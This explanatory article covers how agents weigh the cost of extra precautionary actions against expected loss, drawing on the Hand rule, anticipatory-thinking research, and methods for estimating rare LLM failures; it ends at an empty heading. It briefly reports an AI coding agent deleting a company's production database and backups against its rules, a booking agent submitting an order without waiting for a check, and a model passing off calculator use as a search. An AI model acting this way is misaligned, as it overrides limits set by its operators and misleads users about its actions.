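# Deciding how many extra actions to spend on reducing the risk of failure

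## What is being decided

An agent, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software, can usually make a plan safer by adding to it. It can carry a spare part, take a longer road, confirm a booking or think for another minute. Each addition is certain to take time, money or effort, but the trouble it guards against may never come. Judges, risk engineers and AI researchers have all worked on how much to add, and most of their answers compare what an addition takes with the expected loss it prevents.

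*Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An agent in a grid world called NBeacons has to reach beacons and activate them. Its plan has eight moves. After any move the wind may push it five squares west, and if it lands in a sandpit, it needs three actions to dig itself out. A gust would push it into a sandpit after four of the eight moves. Before setting off, the agent could use one action to buy a grappling hook and another to pack it. The hook would let it get out of a pit in one action instead of three, but if the wind stays calm, the two actions spent getting the hook are wasted.

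As a basic rule, an extra action is worth taking if it reduces expected loss by more than the loss from spending the action. Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over the possible failures when their losses add. Failure here includes both missing the goal and using more actions or other resources than the plan allowed for, so three unplanned actions of digging count.

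Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer give no probability for a gust. Suppose it is one half at each of the four dangerous moves, and that one mishap leaves the others as likely as before (a simplification, since a gust also moves the agent off its route). The agent can then expect 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 actions of digging without the hook, or 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 actions of climbing out with it. Buying and packing the hook takes 2 actions and saves an expected 4, so the agent should do it. If the probability of a gust is only one in ten, the expected loss falls from 1.2 actions to 0.4, and saving 0.8 doesn't justify 2 extra actions. The break-even probability is one quarter. Buying the hook without packing it achieves nothing, so the agent has to evaluate the two steps together.

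In symbols, let p₀ and L₀ be the probability and loss of a failure as things stand, p₁ and L₁ the same quantities after the extra action, and c the action's cost. The agent should take the action when

p₀L₀ − p₁L₁ > c.

The hook reduces the loss from landing in a pit but doesn't change the probability of landing in one. Taking a route with no pits to the west of it would lower that probability. Both count as mitigating actions, and the rule applies to both in the same way.

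### What the next action adds

The best-known early statement of the rule comes from a court case about a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. In the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability that a barge breaks away, P; the gravity of the resulting injury, L; and the burden of adequate precautions, B. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L.

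Read literally, that formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is right only if the precaution removes the whole danger. An attendant on the *Anna C* would have removed only part of it. Hand thought it unlikely that anyone would have listened to him about the mooring lines, so the barge would still have drifted and struck the tanker. But the attendant could have found the leak and called over two nearby tugs that had pumps aboard. That would have prevented the sinking but not the collision damage, so the right comparison is between the cost of keeping him aboard and the sinking damage alone, multiplied by its probability.

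Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, explain the corrected version of the rule, which compares the cost of a precaution with the *change* in probability times the loss. In their example, an accident has a probability of 0.1 and would cost $1,000, for an expected loss of $100. The victim can spend $40 to halve the probability, which saves $50. The injurer can spend $60 to reduce the probability to zero, which saves $100. Each precaution is worth its cost on its own. But once the victim has spent $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so the injurer's $60 precaution is no longer worth its cost.

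The marginal benefit of one more action is the amount by which it reduces expected loss, and the example shows that this depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose a single agent has both options and considers the $40 precaution first. That precaution passes the test, but the $60 one then fails it, leaving the agent with $40 of cost and $50 of expected loss, a total of $90. Taking only the $60 precaution would have brought the total down to $60. The rule is therefore a sound test of whether to add one action to a given starting point, but an agent that accepts each action that passes, in whatever order it considers them, can miss the best combination.

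The residual risk is the expected loss that remains after the chosen actions, which is $50 after the first precaution. Security engineers use the term in nearly the same way. NIST, the US standards agency, describes *residual risk* in its glossary as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. Feldman and Kim let it fall to zero in their example to keep the arithmetic simple. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argue in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that, in practice, more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but cannot eliminate it.

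Kaplan and Garrick also object to expected loss itself. They define a risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and argue that multiplying the two loses information. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $10, yet few people would regard them as the same. The objection is fair, but an agent can keep the expected-loss comparison and add a separate limit on disasters. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for AI agents that act on stored memories. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable, the expected loss is no higher than the loss from holding back, and the probability of a loss above a set threshold stays under its own limit.

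### Plans, policies and the model behind them

A plan, in the simplest sense, is a sequence of actions. The eight moves in NBeacons are a plan, but they include no instruction for an agent in a sandpit. A policy assigns an action to each state the agent might be in, including being in a sandpit.

Policies are defined within a standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and the cost of each step. Many authors use rewards instead of costs, treating a cost as a negative reward. In NBeacons, a state would include the agent's square, whether it is stuck, and whether it has packed the hook. The probabilities in an MDP depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything that will matter later, such as the hook.

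An agent mitigates risk by spending actions to reach a better state. Packing the hook leaves the agent on the same square but lowers the expected number of actions in the rest of the journey. If it lowers that number by more than the two actions packing takes, the best policy includes packing, and risk does not have to be considered separately.

### Three ways to spend

Buying equipment is only one way to reduce the risk of failure. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company with a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had run into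 a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used for trying out changes. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

A little extra effort beforehand might have reduced the risk in three ways. The company could have taken mitigating actions, such as keeping a tested backup where the agent had no access, which would have lowered the loss, or withholding the permission to delete, which would have lowered the probability of failure. The agent could have taken a checking action, such as running a read-only query to find out what its command would affect, which gives information without changing anything. The agent could also have done further thinking, using what it already knew to work out what would follow if it had misread the task, without any contact with the database.

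The three help under different conditions. A hook helps whenever a gust comes, even if the agent has learned nothing about the weather. A weather forecast helps only if some possible forecast would change what the agent does, so an agent that will get the hook regardless should not spend actions on the forecast. Thinking, likewise, is worthwhile only to the extent that it may lead to a better choice. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) relates thinking to checking by noting that Ronald Howard's older theory of information value assigns a value to external information, whereas thinking produces internal information.

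AI researchers have begun to build these distinctions into agents. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study agents that must decide when to stop exploring and commit to an answer, such as a coding agent that can write a test before running its program. The test uses resources, though typically fewer than running buggy code. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's options into asking the user, searching without changing anything, taking a reversible action, and taking an irreversible one. They score each option as the probability of success, minus a weighted penalty for interaction, minus the weighted probability of an unauthorized irreversible act. This is recognizably the same rule, with a separate penalty for one especially bad failure.

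Observing and acting can overlap. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that an agent may have to interact with the environment to get an observation, and that one tool may both return information and carry out actions on the screen. An agent that uses such a tool should account for both effects.

### Two senses of metareasoning

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning and, in the strict sense, concerns which computations to run. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) explains it with a game-playing program. Choosing a move is the object-level decision, while choosing which lines of play to explore first and when to stop is the metalevel decision. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) says an agent should act once no computation has a positive value, where value is the expected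 improvement in the agent's choice minus the cost of the computation. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) models the metalevel problem as its own Markov decision process, with beliefs as states and computations as actions.

In a looser sense, metareasoning also includes an agent's reasoning about the risks of its own plan. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer classify trading X extra actions against Y potential risks as a type of metareasoning because the agent is concerned with whether its plan will achieve its goal, which is a level above the goal itself.

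Buying a grappling hook is an object-level choice under the definition of Hay and colleagues, rather than a computation, because it happens in the world and uses up actions. Ordinary planning could have settled whether to buy one if the designer had put the wind, the pits and the shop into the MDP from the start and there was enough time to solve it. But designers leave things out, and exact planning quickly becomes intractable as the number of states grows. The method of Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer is for an agent that has an incomplete model or too little time to solve it. The agent starts with a plan and goes back over it looking for what could break it.

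One decision can involve both senses of metareasoning. Choosing whether to buy the hook is metareasoning only in the loose sense, but choosing whether to spend another minute estimating the wind before deciding is metareasoning in the strict sense. Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources committed to metareasoning are no longer available for executing the solution.

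### What the rule needs to know

To apply the rule, an agent needs to know the probability of the failure, the loss it would cause, and how much the extra action would change either one. These seem easy to estimate in NBeacons, where a pit uses up three actions and a hook reduces that to one.

Elsewhere all three are hard to get. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023) compares current AI systems to home insurers, who deal with known, stable risks such as fire and flood and have ample records of both. Probabilities are harder to estimate for rare, high-impact risks, which leave few examples to learn from, and in an open world new ones keep appearing. The loss is uncertain because it depends on what happens after the mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the loss from an early irreversible error in a long task includes the whole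 course of events that follows from it, which the agent has to guess at before it acts.

The effect of the action is even harder to estimate, because it is the difference between two futures and the agent sees only one of them. If the agent packs the hook and the air stays calm, it sees only that it spent two actions. If a gust comes, it sees a quick escape and has to infer how much digging it was spared. An agent that skips a precaution also doesn't see what the precaution would have changed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reproduces the recorded reasoning of an AI agent making a group reservation. The agent considered checking with the vendor first, which it described as "an extra round trip but safer", but then authorized and submitted the booking without waiting. Both steps returned success while its question to the provider was still pending.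 That success does not show whether the check would have revealed a problem, or how likely a problem was.

Liu and colleagues got around this problem for software. They saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, ran every permitted kind of action from copies of the same state, and recorded 3,115 outcomes, including those of actions the agent would not otherwise have taken. But they ran each action only once, so each record holds a single outcome rather than an expected one. The method also requires copying the environment and restarting from the copy, which an agent outside a simulation cannot do.

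## Listing the failures a plan is open to

An agent can only consider precautions against failures it has thought of. The wind in NBeacons is easy to think of because it is in the game's rules, but most plans come without a list of the ways they can go wrong, so the agent or its designer has to make one. Psychologists call this skill anticipatory thinking. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer use a definition from earlier research, "deliberate, divergent exploration and analysis of relevant futures to avoid surprise". The aim is to list what will actually happen among the possibilities, even if nobody thought it likely, whereas prediction aims to identify the single most likely outcome.

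Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer turn the idea into a three-step procedure. The agent finds the conditions a finished plan relies on most, then finds events that could remove those conditions, and finally adds actions that make such events less damaging.

### From a plan to its weak points

The procedure needs a plan that records why each step is there. In a planning model, an action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. When an effect of one step supplies a precondition of a later step, the plan contains a causal link between them. A *causal link threat* is another step that could occur between them and undo that condition. For example, if an agent unlocks a door in the morning and plans to walk through it at noon, a caretaker locking it at eleven is a causal link threat.

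The agent finds weak conditions by counting how many steps need each condition and how many times something establishes it before its first use. This pair of counts is the condition's *precondition strength*. A condition is weak if many steps need it and few things establish it. All eight moves in the NBeacons plan require that the agent can move, and only the starting state establishes this, so the counts are eight and one.

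The counts are a rough guide at best. A key that opens the last door on a long route has one use and one source, so it looks less vulnerable than the ability to move, but losing it could make the whole journey pointless. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer give precondition strength as one example of a vulnerability and expect there could be many others.

Next, the agent searches its model for anything that could make the weak condition false. These are called *conditioning events*. In NBeacons, they are the four possible gusts that would leave the agent stuck in a sandpit, one after each of its first four moves.

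The last step adds actions that reduce the impact of those events. A revised version of the paper defines an event's impact as the cost of the actions needed to remove the threat it creates, which here is three digging actions. In NBeacons, the agent adds buying and packing the grappling hook to the start of its plan.

Earlier agents also responded to risks, but their designers wrote the responses in advance. A rover, for example, might have a rule that makes recharging a goal when its battery is low. In the 2019 procedure, the agent derives the risks from its own plan at run time, so it can find a weakness that its designer never wrote a rule for.

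Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer place the procedure in the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA), a two-loop design for software agents. The lower loop perceives the world, makes plans and acts on them, while the upper loop monitors the lower one and changes how it works. The upper loop searches for weak points in its Interpret phase, which flags the plan as risky, diagnoses its vulnerabilities, and sets the goal of finding a safer plan that still achieves the original goal. The Plan phase looks for actions to add or remove, and the Control phase makes the edits.

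The authors report no experiment and leave the implementation to future work. They also don't define the "low" level of risk at which the search for edits should end. Under the basic rule, the agent could stop editing once no further edit, or combination of edits, produces a net saving.

*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first complete implementation of MIDCA's upper loop. The team included Dannenhauer but took a different approach to foresight. Their agent anticipates failure from the goal, before it has a plan, and can hand some of its goals to another agent. This avoids planning for a goal the agent can't achieve, but without a plan the agent has no particular steps to examine for weaknesses.

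### Scoring the additions

To judge a modified plan, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer multiply the share of identified events that the plan mitigates by a measure of how cheaply it does so:

score = (events mitigated ÷ events identified) × (1 − cost of added actions ÷ total impact of mitigated events).

In NBeacons the hook mitigates all four events. It costs two actions, and four events with an impact of three actions each make twelve:

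(4 ÷ 4) × (1 − 2 ÷ 12) = 0.83.

The total saving of twelve actions is too high, because an agent with the hook still needs one action to get out of a pit. Each event therefore saves two actions rather than three, so the total saving is eight and the score falls to 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The formula uses the whole impact of an event where it should use the reduction in impact, the same mistake as reading Hand's formula literally. The paper defines an "anticipatory expectation" as the reduction in action costs that the agent expects from its additions, and using that definition would have given eight.

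A bigger problem is that the formula contains no probabilities. The hook is worth its two actions only if the probability of each gust, q, is above one quarter, but the corrected score is 0.75 for any q. Replacing the 8 with the expected saving, 8q, fixes this. The score is then 0.5 at q = 0.5, zero at the break-even point of q = 0.25, and −1.5 at q = 0.1.

The formula leaves out outcomes so that it measures the potential payoff of preparing, regardless of which future comes to pass. This is sensible, since an agent that packs a hook and meets no wind may still have decided well. But the formula could include probabilities and still meet this aim, because expected loss is also the same whether or not the wind blows on the day.

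Even when a ratio accounts for probabilities, it can rank options in the wrong order. Suppose one precaution takes 1 action and saves an expected 10, while another takes 5 and saves an expected 25. The ratio of net gain to expected savings is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, but their net gains are 9 and 20 actions. An agent that has five actions to spare and can use only one of these precautions should choose the second.

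The share of events mitigated is also a problem because it depends on the length of the list. Suppose the agent searches further and finds a fifth event, too mild to be worth any action. The agent is right to leave it alone, but the share drops to four fifths and the score from 0.75 to 0.6, even though the plan and the world haven't changed. An agent that wanted a high score would therefore have done better not to search further. Expected saving minus cost is a better measure for choosing what to add, and whether the list is good enough needs a separate test.

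### Failures that break no precondition

The 2019 procedure finds events that make a precondition false, but a plan can fail even when all its preconditions are satisfied. For example, the command that deleted PocketOS's database ran without any obstacle.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a simulated kitchen for measuring *latent failures*, a safety engineering term for failures that produce no error when they happen. In its main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the unwashed board. Every step succeeds, but the salad is unsafe. An *immediate failure*, such as trying to chop without holding a knife, stops the plan at once.

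Their program runs a plan one action at a time, checking preconditions and tracking how contamination spreads by contact. After the last step, it checks the final state for problems such as contaminated food or an appliance left on. The team gave 100 cooking tasks to six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model produced error-free plans for more than 17 tasks. Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans contained a latent failure, and most of these failures were irreversible.

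Correcting a plan as problems appear can reduce immediate failures, but it doesn't replace listing the possible failures beforehand. When GPT-5.4 received feedback after each step, through a method called ReAct, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback contained no sign of the latent failures, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions taken while replanning created more chances for contamination and similar hazards. Because added actions can cause failures too, an agent should check them in the same way as the original plan.

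### Events missing from the model

Both the 2019 procedure and the simulated kitchen require someone to describe the danger beforehand. If an agent's model doesn't include wind, the agent won't find a gust when it searches the model for things that stop it from moving.

Cox and colleagues give an example of a gardening agent that has to remove invasive plants and preserve native ones. Its model of spraying herbicide leaves out that the spray also kills plants next to the target, so no search of the model would reveal the danger. The agent finds out only after a native plant dies. When it can't explain the death, the upper loop of MIDCA treats the missing explanation as a fault in the agent's reasoning and sets a goal to learn the missing knowledge. The next plan can then take the danger into account.

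Learning this way doesn't help if the first failure ends the task. In a paper on open worlds first presented in 2022, Amos-Binks and colleagues propose the video game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as a test, partly because death in it is permanent. A player has to retrieve an orb from a dungeon with 100 levels, more than 600 kinds of monster and 100 types of item. The program generates new levels for each game, so an agent may meet an uncommon situation only once.

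The game is hard partly because players must prepare in one place for dangers in another. The dungeon has 24 themed branches. In the spider lair most monsters are poisonous, and in the slime pit they are corrosive, so a player needs the right equipment before going in. Players also choose which of 33 skills to strengthen, and the effects of a poor choice may not show until much later. People face a smaller version of this problem when they pack for a camping trip, because they have to buy rain gear before they leave.

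New mitigations keep appearing too. A player who finds gear that resists poison should reconsider the spider lair, because a risk that once took too many actions to reduce may now take only a few. But the player can carry only so much, so keeping the new gear can mean dropping an item that guards against something else. An agent that lists its risks only once, at the start, will miss both changes. For fights, where a few moves can lead to many outcomes, Amos-Binks and colleagues advise guarding against the very worst outcomes even if the agent can't predict which one will occur.

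The paper's other challenge concerns perception in self-driving cars. A car's vision system may mislabel an unusual object, such as a faded stop sign. It may also label every object correctly but misread the scene, as when a car on a freeway brakes for traffic lights that a truck is carrying. The paper suggests collecting real mistakes like these and using a generative model to produce variations for testing. This would add failures that haven't happened yet to the list, but only ones similar to those that have. The paper outlines challenges and possible solutions but reports no results. There is also always some probability of a failure that no one has listed.

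### Running the plan forward

An agent can simulate a plan to see where it ends up, instead of examining it for weak conditions. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was built and tested to do this. It cites the 2019 procedure, which was presented without a working system, as an inspiration. Each agent has a library of plans from a developer, with several options for each situation in order of preference. Before acting, the agent runs a copy of itself in a model of the environment, always taking the preferred option. It looks for problems the developer has defined, such as missing a deadline, entering a forbidden state, or returning to a place it has already visited, which means it is going in circles.

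A simulation that follows only the preferred option stays small, because the work grows in proportion to the length of the journey. In one test, an agent that always stepped towards its destination got stuck behind a wall. Foreseeing this took a simulation of 10 states. Finding a 19-action route around the wall by changing course late took 2,578 states, and finding a 15-action route by changing course as early as possible took 8,414. An agent that foresees the problem but has not found a way around it can still decline to start, which takes no actions.

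These results assume the model of the environment is perfect. In tests where walls appeared and disappeared at random, the simulation followed the most probable next state and stopped once the accumulated probability of its forecast fell below a threshold. With a wall changing in about one step out of ten and a threshold of 0.9, the agent crossed the grid in only 30% of attempts, because it searched for so long that it missed its deadline. The agent therefore also has to decide how long to search.

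Following the most probable state also misses unlikely failures, which is a more serious drawback when the aim is to list failures. If each gust in NBeacons had a probability of 0.3, the hook would be worth getting, but the simulated journey would contain no gusts. Hübner and colleagues' method therefore works well for detecting that a plan will probably fail, but poorly for finding the less likely failures that many precautions are meant for.

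Language models can do a looser kind of simulation in words. Lu and colleagues prompted their models to predict the state of the kitchen before each action, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary. They compared this step-by-step foresight with Self-Refine, in which the model drafts a whole plan and then reviews it once against a checklist. The average numbers of failures per plan for the two strongest responders were:

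| Prompt | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, latent | Claude Opus 4.6, immediate | Claude Opus 4.6, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.75 | 1.11 | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Self-Refine | 1.22 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Step-by-step foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that foresight is much the better method clearly holds for immediate failures. For latent failures the two methods performed about equally, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with a single review. A further test on GPT-5.4 suggests why. Asking the model only to track the state of the kitchen left latent failures unchanged at 1.13 per plan, while asking it only to check for hazards halved them to 0.55. A reminder to look for danger seems to have helped more than careful simulation. The Self-Refine checklist named food safety and appliance safety, which the kitchen program also tests for, so the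 results may overstate how well checklists work in general.

Other researchers give the agent a separate simulator, usually called a world model. In *SafePred* (2026), a language model predicts the short-term and long-term consequences of each action an agent is about to take on a computer, then names any safety rules those consequences would break. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tests whether agents use a simulator when they have the choice, and finds that having one does not ensure that they use it well. In one scenario, an agent trapped in a room can simulate breaking down the door or crawling through a vent before committing to either.

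A simulator also has errors, and a planner is liable to choose plans that depend on them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that errors can build up over a long simulated sequence and that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If an obstacle drops out of the simulation, the path through it looks clear, and the planner may choose that path for that reason. An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the fewest predicted failures may thus pick one whose failures the model can't predict. Checking the chosen plan by a different method would guard against this better than rerunning the simulation.

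### Checklists from past failures

Engineers had formal methods for listing failures long before language models. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes several. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a bottom-up method, the analyst considers how each component of a system could fail and predicts the effects. Other methods start from an undesired event and trace its causes. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) takes each part of a process and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Applied to a move in NBeacons, "more" prompts the analyst to consider that the agent might travel farther than it meant to, even if nobody has mentioned wind. Such methods are useful because they make the analyst consider every part, including the ones that seem safe.

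Writing a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is also laborious, which makes it an obvious job for a language model. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, finds that language models speed up the work and can suggest failures missing from the analysis. But their ratings of severity, likelihood and ease of detection are inconsistent, and people still have to validate the result. Even where the ratings aren't useful, a language model's list of failures may help an agent decide how many actions to spend on reducing risk.

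In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a checklist for an agent from its own past attempts. They ran the agent three times on each practice task and kept the tasks where it had both succeeded and failed. A language model compared the attempts to find the planning mistakes that led to the failures. After merging the results and removing the narrow ones by hand, the team had three types of error: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading sources too shallowly. The agent then checked each new plan against this list before acting.

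In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to fetch an archived picture of the page. The review showed that the agent's tool for visiting pages couldn't retrieve images, so the agent read the archived page's source code instead and found the answer. A causal-link analysis could have revealed the same mistake only if someone had written down every tool's limits as preconditions.

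On the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, the method raised the number that GPT-4.1 solved from 76 (46%) to 96 (58%). With the rest of the method but without the list of errors, the agent solved 50%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the list, and asking a model to criticise its plan without one was of limited help. The agent could also replan during a task, and removing that ability reduced the result to 52%. The total cost rose from $46.31 to $54.48, or about 41 cents for each additional task solved.

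The reviewer objected to 74% of the plans it saw. Some of those objections may have been unnecessary, since the plain agent solved nearly half the tasks without a reviewer. A needless revision on GAIA uses only a little computing time. But when each objection leads to a real precaution, such as a phone call or a detour, the effort spent on precautions could outweigh the losses they prevent. Before acting on a listed failure, the agent still has to estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

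Some precautions help even when the list has gaps. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* describes making a system stronger than necessary, so that it can survive unexpected events, and dividing it into compartments, so that damage can't spread. A backup that PocketOS's agent couldn't reach would have protected the data from a misread instruction, a faulty script or an intruder, whether or not anyone had listed all three. The grappling hook gets the agent out of a sandpit however the agent got there. An agent that doubts that its list is complete has reason to prefer precautions that limit the loss from many causes over ones that block a single cause.

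## Estimating probabilities and the effect of an action

To apply the basic rule to a listed failure, an agent needs to know how likely the failure is under the current plan and how likely it would be after the extra action. Both probabilities are hard to estimate before acting, because a reasonable number of trials will include few rare failures or none, and often nobody has tried the action in that situation. Even fairly good estimates may not be enough to decide whether to take the action, since the difference between them can be smaller than the error in either.

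### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has done a task n times without failing, and that the runs are independent with the same failure probability p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

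p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could still be 0.9%, and a system that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million runs without a failure.

Testing many situations once each can miss failures that testing each one many times would find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five language models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

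The basic rule needs a best guess of the probability of failure, so the upper limit is the wrong number to use, and zero is a poor guess too. A common method is to add half a failure to the count and one to the number of runs, so 300 runs without a failure give 0.5/301, or about one in 600. Another convention adds one failure and two runs, which gives about one in 300. When no failures have been observed, the estimate depends largely on the convention used.

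### How many trials an effect takes

Now suppose the agent wants to know whether an action halves a failure rate p. It does n runs without the action and n with it, and expects np failures in the first set and np/2 in the second. Counts of rare events vary by roughly the square root of their expected value, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(1.5np). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

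np/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5np), which gives np ≈ 47.

The agent therefore needs to see about 47 failures without the action and about 24 with it. If the failure happens once in 1,000 runs without the action, that takes 47,000 runs of each kind, or 94,000 in total. If it happens once in 100 runs, 4,700 runs of each kind are enough.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had this problem with a real mitigation. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B extra training to write code that compares secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever the tokens are. A failure was writing an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The original model and the retrained one typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs each, which was too few to show whether the training had helped. Telling the two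 failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand runs.

Few agents can repeat a task that often before doing it, so most estimates have to come from somewhere other than direct trials.

### Simulated trials

A simulator can run trials that would be too slow or too damaging in the real world. If it can replay the same starting state and random events with and without the action, every failure that disappears is one the action prevented. Detecting the same halving then takes about 16,000 pairs of runs, or 32,000 runs instead of 94,000, provided the action never causes a failure of its own.

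The failure rate in a simulator may differ from the rate outside it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this gap for the company's own models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

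The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulated rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from users changing what they asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

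Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful when rates changed, beating that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. An agent doing a familiar task in a familiar setting may therefore learn as much from its past failure rate as from a simulation. If the agent is considering a new action, the past rate only estimates the chance of failure without that action, so the agent still has to estimate the chance of failure with it.

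### Making the failure common

Another approach is to study a version of the system that fails often, then correct for the difference. In importance sampling, the tester draws outcomes from the altered version and gives each failure a weight equal to its probability in the real system divided by its probability in the altered one. If p(x) and q(x) are those two probabilities for outcome x, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k runs is

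(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Suppose the altered version fails in one run out of ten, and each kind of failure is 1,000 times as likely in it as in the real system. In 500 runs it fails about 50 times. Each failure counts as a thousandth of a failure in the real system, so the real system's estimated failure probability is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred runs of the real system would probably have produced no failures.

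Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful answers from a language model by adjusting its internal activations to make such answers more likely. Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolated instead. They blended a model with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse, measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests, and extended the trend to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling to separate requests that the model obeyed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never obeyed. That task is easier than measuring how often the model obeys each request.

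ALE combines the two ideas. Reichherzer and colleagues amplify a failure by reversing the change that safety training made. They then use the failures in one batch of 1,024 checked runs to estimate both the amplified rate and how fast it falls towards the real rate as the amplification is reduced. They choose how far to amplify using a scan that takes less compute and doesn't check for failures. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-1,000 failure from a one-in-100,000 failure, but it would be too coarse to show that an action halved a rate, unless the errors in the two estimates largely cancelled out.

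All these methods can go badly wrong when the altered system fails in different ways from the real one. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives a toy example in which the real model calls users a buffoon once in 100,000 replies and a numbskull once in a million. The altered model says "numbskull" constantly but almost never "buffoon", so extrapolating from it would put the rate of insults at one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. Reichherzer and colleagues found the same problem on a coding task, where none of the real model's failing programs turned up in the amplified runs. Importance sampling gave estimates that were too low by a factor of more than 60, while their extrapolation was only about 30% too high. On another task with poor coverage, however, the extrapolation was too low by a factor of about eight.

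Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, add that importance sampling requires producing many failures during testing. This is harmless if the failure is a line of code that nobody runs, but it can cause harm if the failure is a robot dropping something heavy. The method also requires the probability of each outcome under both versions, which a developer can get from a language model but a traveller can't get from the weather.

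### Near misses and precursors

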